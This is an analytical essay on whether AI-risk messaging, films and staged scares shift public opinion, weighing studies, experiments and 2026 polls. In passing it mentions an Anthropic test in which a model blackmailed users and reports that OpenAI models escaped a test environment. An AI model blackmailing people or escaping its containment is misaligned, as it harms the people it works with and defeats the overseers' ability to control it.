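| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all about the subject.)

Newcomers changed their views most, as expected, since people who already know an argument learn little from hearing it again. The fall among experts amounts to two people. Respondents were also asked about their familiarity only after the event, so the talk may have changed how much they thought they had known beforehand.

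A bigger problem is that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and they put the risk at about 50% before it began. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who answered a similar question gave an average of 16.2%. Sceptics might have stayed away, and they might have reacted quite differently to the talk. There was no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt they ought to agree with a speaker they had just applauded. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, so if people who weren't persuaded were more likely to leave early, the reported average rise is too high. Soares also had an obvious interest in the result. The paper describes most of these limitations frankly.

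An earlier study tested whole articles and videos on less committed people. For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023), Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50, each shown a different article or video. She worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

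Georgiadis also asked participants to list events that could cause human extinction, before and after they watched a video about AI and extinction. On average, 40% ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. This may not show that AI became more salient to them, since anyone who has just watched such a video knows which answer the researcher has in mind. That study had no comparison group either.

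The effects are surprisingly similar in size. Five headlines moved the average by 3% to 7% of the length of the scale, a whole article or video by about 7 points in 100, and an hour of argument at Harvard by about 6. The questions and audiences differed too much for a proper comparison, and only the headline figure comes from a randomised experiment. Still, the Harvard result is poor evidence that sustained argument persuades people much more than a few headlines do. The best sign that it might is the 12-point rise among newcomers, but that group had only 15 people.

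### How long do the effects last?

Nobody knows how long these effects last. Hoes and Gilardi, Bingaman and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions within minutes of the headline, sentence or talk. Georgiadis did not investigate duration either, but cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. If that held for the Zurich headlines, the February rise of 0.28 points would shrink to about 0.14.

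There is some evidence that the effects of news framing in general last beyond the initial exposure. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* (2026) cites a systematic review that found this in studies that followed people over time. The effects of takeover headlines could last longer or fade sooner. The headlines are vivid, so people may remember them, but people also use chatbots every day and see for themselves that most conversations are uneventful.

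Silva Luna and colleagues came closest to testing that, in a second experiment with 868 Germans. Participants read an article about AI and labour shortages that stressed either progress or risk. They then chatted with a bot about a different subject, brain–computer interfaces, and rated how far they trusted it. Those who had read the progress article rated their trust only about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The risk article did leave people more afraid, and more fearful people trusted the bot slightly less, but the article's effect on trust through fear was only about 0.05 points.

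The whole session took about 14 minutes. Participants were judging one polite assistant, not AI in general, so we can't conclude that a few minutes with a real chatbot cancels the effect of an alarming article. Someone can find a chatbot trustworthy on brain implants whether or not they believe its successors will take over.

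## Do films and science fiction shape views of real AI?

Many people have watched films since childhood in which machines turn on their makers, while a news article takes only a few minutes to read. Researchers have looked most closely for these films' influence in a dispute about weapons.

### The campaign against "killer robots"

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In 2013 a coalition of advocacy groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a treaty banning these weapons. Opponents complained that the name used science fiction imagery to stir up fear, and Forbes columnist Gregory McNeal accused the campaigners of "scare tactics". Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, pointed out that this complaint makes sense only if the phrase "killer robots" frightens people more than "autonomous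 weapons" does.

Carpenter tested this in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. One question described the weapons to half of the respondents in dry military language and to the other half as "lethal robots". Another used "autonomous weapons" for half and "killer robots" for half. She reported on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under any name, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. Comparing two groups of 500 gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the test could have missed only a small effect. When a reader suggested that a comic-book label might make the issue look less serious, Carpenter answered that she had wanted to check that too, and that the label had little effect in either direction.

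Kevin Young and Carpenter tested a slightly stronger reminder of fiction than a label in a survey experiment published in 2018 and summarised on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered it afterwards. Asking about the films first is what psychologists call priming, which means bringing something to mind just before asking for an opinion. If thinking about *The Terminator* makes people more hostile to robotic weapons, the primed half should have been more opposed.

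Across the whole sample, opposition to the weapons was no higher when the film questions came first. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than other people, and even more so when those questions came first. Young and Carpenter therefore answered both yes and no to the question of whether science fiction affects politics. It seemed to matter only for devoted fans, a small part of the population. The researchers described the effect among fans as strong, but their summary gives no figure for it.

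The result for fans is less certain than the result for the public. If one respondent in ten counted as a fan, the priming comparison rested on about 50 fans in each half, and the margin of error would be around 20 points. The experiment shows only that a reminder of films doesn't change most people's answers. Everyone in the unprimed half had grown up with the same films, so the experiment can't show what people would have answered if Hollywood had never made films about killer robots. Carpenter's wording test and this experiment may also draw on the same 1,000 people, so we shouldn't treat them as independent evidence.

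When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their opposition to autonomous weapons in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not leaving decisions about killing to machines. That fits the view that people fear these weapons because of what they do, as does a finding described in *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), a reply to Carpenter in Duck of Minerva. Support for the weapons rose when a survey presented them as more necessary, while a scary name for them did not change opinions.

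Carpenter also interviewed leading advocates and observed key campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She had already written on the blog that, based on her conversations with them, the "killer robots" label was always more about getting the media interested, and that it seemed to have worked. Campaigners used particular films in the same way. In 2014, the year a remake of *RoboCop* reached cinemas, the campaign's website carried a post titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Even if a label doesn't change opinions, it could still raise salience by attracting more reporters, but neither experiment measured that.

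### Why surveys of viewers can't settle it

Many surveys have compared how much science fiction people watch with their opinions about technology. Heavy viewers tend to have more reservations about robots but also to be keener on AI and gene editing.

We can't tell from either pattern what effect the films had. People who are already excited about technology may choose to watch more science fiction, and people who are already nervous about robots may remember robot films better when a survey asks about them. Suppose half the people in a survey are technology enthusiasts. Among the enthusiasts, 60% watch science fiction and 70% support AI. Among the others, 20% watch science fiction and 40% support AI. Even if the films had no effect on anyone, the survey would find that 62.5% of viewers support AI, compared with 50% of non-viewers.

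Researchers can adjust for enthusiasm and other traits only if they have measured them, as they usually do for age, income and politics. The same problem affects part of the killer robots study, because it randomly assigned who thought about films first but not who was a fan.

### A film with a friendly robot

Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people to films. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues did this with 56 students, mostly women aged about 21. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his household robot. The other 27 watched a film of similar length about a man who says he has invented a time machine. All the students answered questions about robots that care for the elderly after the film and again online about 16 days later.

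Students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such robots could do than those who had not. The gap was one point on a five-point scale straight after the film and 0.97 points two weeks later. Few studies of AI messages measure effects again after a delay, so this is useful evidence that a film can leave a lasting impression.

The film's effect on acceptance is much less clear. Students who saw the robot film were 0.16 points more willing to use a care robot, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. The researchers still describe a route from the film to acceptance. For each extra point of clarity, students felt 0.38 points more strongly that such robots fitted their own principles, and each extra point on that measure went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one. Multiplied together, these give a gain in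 willingness of 0.30 points for each extra point of clarity.

But random assignment can show cause only for the first step, from the film to clarity. The other two steps are correlations, as in the experiment with the AI investment adviser. The predicted gain is also nearly twice the overall gain, so if the route exists, something else about the film must have had the opposite effect. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can also put people off it.

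Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that robot films only frighten people. The result may not hold for every film, since this robot was kind, and the researchers say that a story about dangerous human arrogance might have had a more negative effect. They also describe an earlier experiment by Mara and Appel, in which people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a factual leaflet about it.

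In another experiment in their review, Rapp and colleagues found that people use information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but less so when the story has a fantastic setting. Audiences may therefore partly discount what they learn from a film about killer robots. Nothing about a staged press conference prompts them to discount what a robot says there, so the press conference has an advantage in persuading them.

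### What *The Day After* changed

There is no comparable research on a frightening film about AI. The nearest case is *The Day After*, a Cold War drama in which a nuclear war with the Soviet Union destroys Lawrence, Kansas. The American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. More than 80 million Americans watched, about a third of the population, though advocates today often say 100 million. Overpeck (2012) describes weeks of media coverage, including attacks that came close to calling the film unpatriotic.

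Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of the film *The Day After* and again after it. Nuclear war became more salient to respondents. They rated their chances of surviving one lower, had less desire to survive, and felt less able to prevent one through their own political actions. Schofield and Pavelchak called this reaction "depressive", but respondents also became more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

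Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around the film, which is plausible because it was hard to avoid. But other news could also have caused the changes. In the week of the broadcast, West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of American missiles and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva. A survey that compares the same people before and after the broadcast can't separate the film's effect from the effect of this news.

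Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) found much less in *Before and after the day after*. They ran national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film, and found that it did not transform people's views on nuclear war or armaments. Messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and antinuclear groups showed no new movement forming. The one surprise was a gain for President Reagan, whose arms policy many people had expected the film to damage.

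The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Schofield and Pavelchak mostly asked how people felt and how much the issue mattered to them, while the telephone polls focused on policy. The film may well have made people think harder and feel worse about nuclear war without changing what they wanted the government to do. Intending to join an antinuclear group is also much easier than joining one.

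The thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found no effect of watching the film, but it found that people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch. If the film lowered that sense of control, as Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents suggest, a survey comparing viewers with non-viewers afterwards could miss the drop because the viewers had started higher.

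The claim that the film changed policy depends largely on its effect on Reagan. He saw it at Camp David in October, before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", according to Williams (2018). *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a forum post calling for a similar film about AI, repeats the common claim that the earlier film contributed to his later turn towards arms control. It may have, but in the same diary entry Reagan concluded that the country needed both a deterrent, which was already his policy, and an effort to make sure nuclear war never happened.

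### Does AI lack a Hiroshima?

People who want the public to worry about AI often cite *The Day After* as a model. Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who appears in the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*, compared the two films in an interview, according to Netflix Junkie's *'The AI Doc' 2026 Draws Inspiration from 'The Day After'*.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, doubt that the model would work for AI. They accept that the 1983 film moved opinion, but think it could only because nuclear destruction had already happened. Schoolchildren saw pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of adults remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can connect it with their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners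 to talk about jobs and children instead, so the argument supports a strategy they already favour.

The argument is reasonable but has weak points. The bombed cities it refers to were in Europe and Asia, while the audience for *The Day After* was American. Many American veterans had seen the ruins, but most of the people watching in 1983 knew nuclear war only from pictures, as people today know AI takeover. The surveys also only partly support the success that the argument is meant to explain. If the film hardly changed views on arms policy, then the memory of Hiroshima didn't give it the power to change them.

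The forum post concedes that nuclear fear had a real history behind it and proposes a way around the problem. Its ideal film would open in 2025 with the flawed chatbots that viewers already use, escalate very slowly, and leave the catastrophe until the last few minutes. Viewers could then connect the story to their own experience. Since the post appeared, the hacking incidents of 2026 have also given filmmakers real events to draw on, though a break-in at a software company is far less serious than the destruction of a city. No experiment has compared such a film with a conventional robot thriller, so the proposal remains a guess.

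The post also credits *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about swarms of killer drones, with starting policy debates after a screening at the UN, but UN delegates were already discussing autonomous weapons by May 2014, more than three years before the film came out.

### Film images without the film

Most people who worry about Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in *The Terminator*, didn't get the idea from a campaign film, and some haven't seen *The Terminator* either. Young and Carpenter noticed that news outlets were illustrating articles about the proposed weapons treaty with a picture of a Terminator. An editor looking for a stock photo of AI will find many humanoid robots and very few credit-scoring systems. News outlets also refer readers to the films themselves. ABC News' *AI might be watching you*, a guide to AI on screen, quotes *The Terminator*'s director,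 James Cameron, as saying, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen."

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) looked for traces of these images in 60 interviews with Budapest students who were not studying science or technology. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they really expected.

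Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. The students had picked up the plots from jokes, memes and conversation. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." People who don't mention films as a reason for their fears may therefore still be drawing on them, which weakens the evidence from Young and Carpenter's written answers.

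The students described bad futures easily, often just by naming a film. Their good futures were vague, or involved smart homes and robots that do the washing-up. But they could picture a robot uprising without necessarily expecting one. Most thought the films exaggerated a real problem. Only six called the films entirely unrealistic and two called them highly realistic. Those who thought the worst scenarios possible typically put them 100 or 200 years away. A few said the films' relentless gloom had made them more positive about AI.

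Vicsek and Pinter fear that these vivid, distant dangers draw attention away from nearer ones such as biased software. Their interviews show which dangers students find easiest to describe, but not whether students would worry more about bias if *The Terminator* didn't exist. Asking people to imagine a "very negative future" with robots also makes them likely to mention films. Film images may affect what people imagine about AI more than their opinions of it. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, images of film villains did not by themselves change support for developing, funding or banning AI.

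Half of the Budapest interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. In the earlier group, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri and got most of their ideas about where AI was heading from films. The later group talked more about their own use of chatbots and about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some of them thought the chatbots' fluency made the old film plots more believable, while others had used chatbots enough to find those plots overblown.

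## What do polls show as AI fears filled the news?

Opinion polls measure what a whole country thinks after years of headlines, robot shows and films. In September 2026, several American pollsters asked about AI while warnings from inside Anthropic and OpenAI were leading the news, so their results approximate public opinion during an AI scare.

### The September polls

For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll phoned randomly generated numbers and asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the Americans polled, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a headline figure of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

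In the same poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. A third is still a large share, but we would expect the opposite order if years of rebellious robots had taught Americans to fear mainly the machines.

Most respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This doesn't contradict the Quinnipiac result, since someone can worry about both dangers. CBS recorded each worry separately, while Quinnipiac made people pick the bigger one.

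The third poll, by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults on 24–28 September about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The question doesn't show what people fear, because a driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving truck and a researcher who expects human extinction would both say "too fast".

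### What did the Politico poll measure?

The most widely reported result came from a Politico poll. The London firm Public First interviewed 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September, starting five days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The newspaper rounded the 63% total up to "about two-thirds". The margin of error was 2.2 points.

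Futurism's article on the same poll, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. That leaves about 15% who gave another answer or no answer.

Neither article quotes the question, but the answers make it fairly clear that Public First asked people to judge the size of a risk, while "terrified" describes a feeling. Futurism's "terrified" majority would include someone who judged the risk moderate but wasn't worried about it.

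The choice of cut-off matters as much as the choice of adjective. Only 37% picked "almost certain" or "significant", so an editor could have written, just as accurately, that 63% of Americans did not call the risk significant. The two headlines would have given opposite impressions of the same result.

### Similar opinions, different totals

Three months earlier a poll had produced a much lower figure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. (The 25% in the title leaves out the few who also ranked AI among their top issues.)

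Put in date order, the three results are 27% in June, 63% in mid-September and 73% at the end of September. It looks as if fear almost tripled over a summer. But one poll counted people who called extinction likely, the next counted people who saw at least a moderate risk, and the last counted people who were at least somewhat concerned. Imagine 100 people whose opinions never change:

| Estimated chance that AI destroys humanity | People | Calls it likely | Sees at least a moderate risk | Is concerned |
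|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 60% | 27 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| About 15% | 36 | No | Yes | Yes |
| About 2%, but finds the thought upsetting | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| Practically zero | 27 | No | No | No |
| Total answering yes | | 27 | 63 | 73 |

I chose the group sizes to match the polls, so the example shows only that the three totals could occur without anyone changing their mind. Some people probably did change their minds. The polls also sampled slightly different populations, registered voters in one and all adults in the others.

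"Concerned" gives the largest total partly because people can be concerned about a catastrophe they think is very unlikely. Roser's (2026) careful comparison of five surveys, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, restates Quinnipiac's result as 73% of Americans believing that there is a risk to humanity's survival, but Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were. Some of the people who answered "not so concerned" presumably also think there is a small risk.

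Advocacy groups' questions are often more leading. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress had a pollster ask 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. The question gave examples, including nuclear weapons and "blackmailing users" (Demand Progress, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025). The 63% who said yes happen to match Politico's total, but the result means much less because it is hard to deny that a technology "could" be dangerous. The blackmail example presumably came from Anthropic's test, which had gone viral that spring. If so, a question meant to measure what people already thought was prompting them with an invented office scenario.

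The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought such AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who is optimistic about AI because they expect proper safeguards could also agree.

Some of the concern may not be about AI. In March 2026, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. The question did not name AI. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported a total of 36% when YouGov asked about AI by name in late 2024. The dates are too far apart for a proper comparison, but some people seem willing to worry about whatever a pollster asks about.

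### Middle answers

Offering a neutral answer can also change a poll's results. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 55% said more harm, 34% said more good and 11% had no opinion (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In May, Gallup asked 3,270 adults a similar question but offered a third answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 52% chose the third answer, 39% chose more harm and 9% chose more good.

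If the two samples held the same opinions and the questions differed only in the middle option, removing that option would have moved 16 points to "harm", 25 to "good" and 11 to "no opinion". More of the people in the middle would then lean towards AI than against it, and Gallup's 9% would badly understate how many Americans see something good in it. The assumption isn't quite right, because Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives and Gallup asked about AI in general, but the comparison shows that one extra answer can conceal which way many people lean.

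Two YouGov polls show a similar swing. In a poll of 6–9 March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative and 16% mostly or entirely positive. Three weeks later, in a survey of 1,099 adults, YouGov (2026) found 46% negative and 31% positive. The difference probably comes from the answer options, since optimism can hardly have nearly doubled in three weeks while pessimism barely changed. The later survey offered "somewhat positive", which is easier to agree with than "mostly positive", and replaced "equally positive and negative" with "neither".

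The later survey also asked people about AI's effect on their own lives. 31% gave a positive answer and 28% a negative one. The negative share was roughly half the 55% who had told Quinnipiac's interviewers about ten days earlier that AI would do them more harm than good.

How pollsters recruit people also affects the results. Quinnipiac dials random phone numbers, and Pew and Gallup recruit their panels at random, while YouGov's panel consists of volunteers. Roser left volunteer panels out of his comparison because they can give very inaccurate results. In one volunteer poll, a fifth of adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel.

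### Who likes AI?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that views of AI varied widely by subject and were not all negative. The center, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked about AI's likely effect on thirteen areas of life over ten years. On medical research, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. On personal privacy, 6% expected a positive effect and 69% a negative one. Frequent AI users were evenly split on its effect on the country as a whole, with 29% positive and 29% negative.

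Still, the balance of opinion is negative in all five surveys that Roser compared, which use different wording and recruit respondents at random. In the last of them, held in October after the warnings, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about AI's effect on society, and 17% called it "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". The general direction is therefore fairly reliable, even though no single percentage is.

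### What the repeated questions show

Pollsters have to repeat the same question to find out whether opinion has changed, and few have done so for long. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys on AI capture opinion at only one point in time.

Comparing results from different pollsters doesn't reliably show how opinion changed. Fox News found that 59% of voters thought AI was moving too fast in January 2026, YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and the Associated Press and NORC found 64% in September. Treating these figures as a trend would imply that the September warnings made people less worried.

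The best repeated questions are these, with Pew's coming from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026):

| Pollster | Answer counted | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) |
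| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (Mar 2026), 53% (Sept 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the US will be negative | 42% (Feb–Mar 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |

The only big jump in Pew's series came between December 2022 and August 2023, when concern rose by 14 points. ChatGPT had come out just before the earlier survey, and the extinction statement appeared in May 2023. The rise could equally well have come from warnings frightening people or from millions of people trying a chatbot and wondering about their jobs.

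Pew's figure has barely moved since then. In June 2025, a few weeks after the blackmail test first made headlines, concern was a point lower than the year before. In June 2026, almost five months after Moltbook, it was two points higher. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so neither change means much. If those shows frightened the country, the effect was too small or too brief for this question to detect. But the question is about AI in daily life, and someone newly afraid of a takeover might already have been "more concerned than excited".

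Quinnipiac's polls seem to show a larger shift, with the share of people expecting more harm than good from AI rising 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting more good fell about four points and the share with no opinion fell about seven, so much of the change looks like undecided people making up their minds. By late September, after the escapes from test environments, Coxon's posts and the chief executives' warnings, the share expecting more harm was two points lower than in March. Two polls of about 1,400 people each can differ by nearly four points by chance, so the two-point drop is best read as no detectable change.

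Gallup's figures are also a reason for some caution about the 11-point rise. A series that starts in 2023 shows a dip and a recovery, but Quinnipiac's starts in April 2025, possibly near the bottom of the dip, so its surge may be a recovery.

Quinnipiac's number did not change after the September warnings, perhaps because the question is about day-to-day life. Coxon warned of a threat to human life, and a listener could believe the warning without expecting AI to make their daily life worse. People may also have largely made up their minds by March. Or the warnings may have alarmed some people and made others more skeptical, which would leave the average unchanged.

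Quinnipiac's question about survival, the source of the 73%, would be a better test, but the release gives no earlier figure for it. YouGov has asked about the end of humanity since 2023. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The whole country saw roughly the same robots, chatbots and headlines, so exposure alone doesn't explain the gap well. People seem to have taken their reaction partly from their political side, and President Trump had called talk of such risks a hoax.

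An Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September also contradicts the flat trend, at least in its headline. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. YouGov and Quinnipiac could both be right if more people came to see the risks as very serious without changing their view of whether AI will help or harm them personally.

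### Why timing cannot settle the cause

Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm from AI rose between April 2025 and March 2026. During that period, the blackmail study made news worldwide and Moltbook gained and then lost public attention, but other changes could also have made people more negative about AI.

Worry about jobs is the strongest rival explanation for the rise in expected harm. In the same two Quinnipiac polls, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, a bigger change than in expected harm. The share of workers concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Gallup found the same combination among 18- to 29-year-olds, with the share expecting fewer jobs rising by 13 points in one year and the share seeing more harm than good rising by 11. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026)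 notes that worry over job loss has appeared throughout its research on AI.

In practice, one person can have several fears about AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll. His first concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said, "People relate to that." A poll that recorded only that Theusch was worried about AI would not show which of the two worried him.

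But worries about jobs can't fully explain concern about AI either. The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose seven points in Pew's surveys between August 2024 and June 2026, while general concern rose one point. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had grown since March 2025, while the share of people expecting AI to cut jobs in their own industry had fallen. Since the two fears can move in opposite directions, at least some of the fear of extinction must have another source.

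Electricity is another candidate, since AI data centres use a great deal of it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 24% named blackouts, ahead of the 21% who named job losses. Annenberg's surveys give some reason to doubt that these concerns affect views of AI itself. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell slightly, from 42% to 39%. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the difference between the two results.

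Personal use is the hardest to interpret because it doesn't consistently go with more favorable views of AI. People who don't use AI are more negative about it. In March, YouGov found that 62% of those who had seen it used but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society. But between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% while opinion got worse. In Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 used AI more than those over 65 and were also more negative, by 47% to 30%.

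People also decide whether to use AI partly based on what they think of it. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of non-users expecting AI to have a bad effect on the country rose from 46% to 54%, while among heavy users it fell from 34% to 29%. The share of people who had not used AI in the past month also grew, from 16% to 21%. The gap may have widened because opinions in the two groups changed, or because some critics stopped using chatbots. The second would make non-users more negative and heavy users more positive as groups, even if nobody changed their opinion.

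Reinterviewing the same people, as Annenberg does, is still the most promising way to study a scare. Its second round of interviews ended on 19 July 2026, two days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, so it measured opinion before the news. A third round could show which people changed their minds afterwards, and whether they were the ones who had heard most about the escapes. It would still lack a comparison group, because people who follow AI news closely differ in other ways from people who don't. A matching survey in a country where the warnings got little coverage would help, but all the repeated questions above come from the United States.

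## Do staged scares make people take AI risk less seriously?

By September 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were concerned about AI, but staged scares could still lead people to take the danger less seriously. Concern doesn't always make AI a priority, since even someone who expects it to kill everyone can care more about the price of groceries. People who learn that a human, not an AI, wrote a frightening post can also decide that other warnings are stunts.

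### Expecting extinction, voting on prices

In The Argument's June poll, where 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, only 6% listed AI among their two top issues, as Jain reports. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and did not list AI, so only about 2% did both. Subtraction gives the rest:

| Out of 100 voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
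| Think extinction from AI is likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Do not | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI highly (2 of every 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 of every 73). If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect 1.6% of voters to give both (27% of the 6% who ranked AI highly), and about 2% did.

Rounding matters because these numbers are small. If the 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the quarter anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, the overlap could be as low as 1% or as high as 3%. At 1%, the voters who expected extinction were less likely than others to rank AI highly, while at 3% they were at least twice as likely. Chance also adds about two points of uncertainty to the gap. But even if the overlap was 3%, nearly nine in ten of the people who expected extinction put two other issues ahead of AI.

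The headline on the poll, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. They would include a voter who ranked AI third, behind rent and health insurance. The question as Jain reports it also gives no time frame, and someone who expects extinction in 200 years can sensibly worry about this month's bills first. Some people may also have called extinction "likely" without much thought, since agreeing in a survey has no consequences.

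Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. He compares AI to abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but not how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, feared that only a crisis would make AI a priority.

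### Did the summer's incidents change the ranking?

The hacking incidents that companies disclosed from July, and the September warnings, were a mild version of such a crisis. Before them, AI ranked very low among voters' priorities. In May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts chose it as the top priority for Congress (Navigator Research, *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines*, 2026). In early July, Pew asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every answer given by at least 4% of them. The economy had 29%, and AI was not on the list.

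In October, after the September warnings, the Associated Press and NORC found that 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1% or 6%, because people could name as many issues as they liked. AI ranked below the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war in Iran (64%). Without an earlier reading of the same question, we can't tell whether the warnings changed AI's share.

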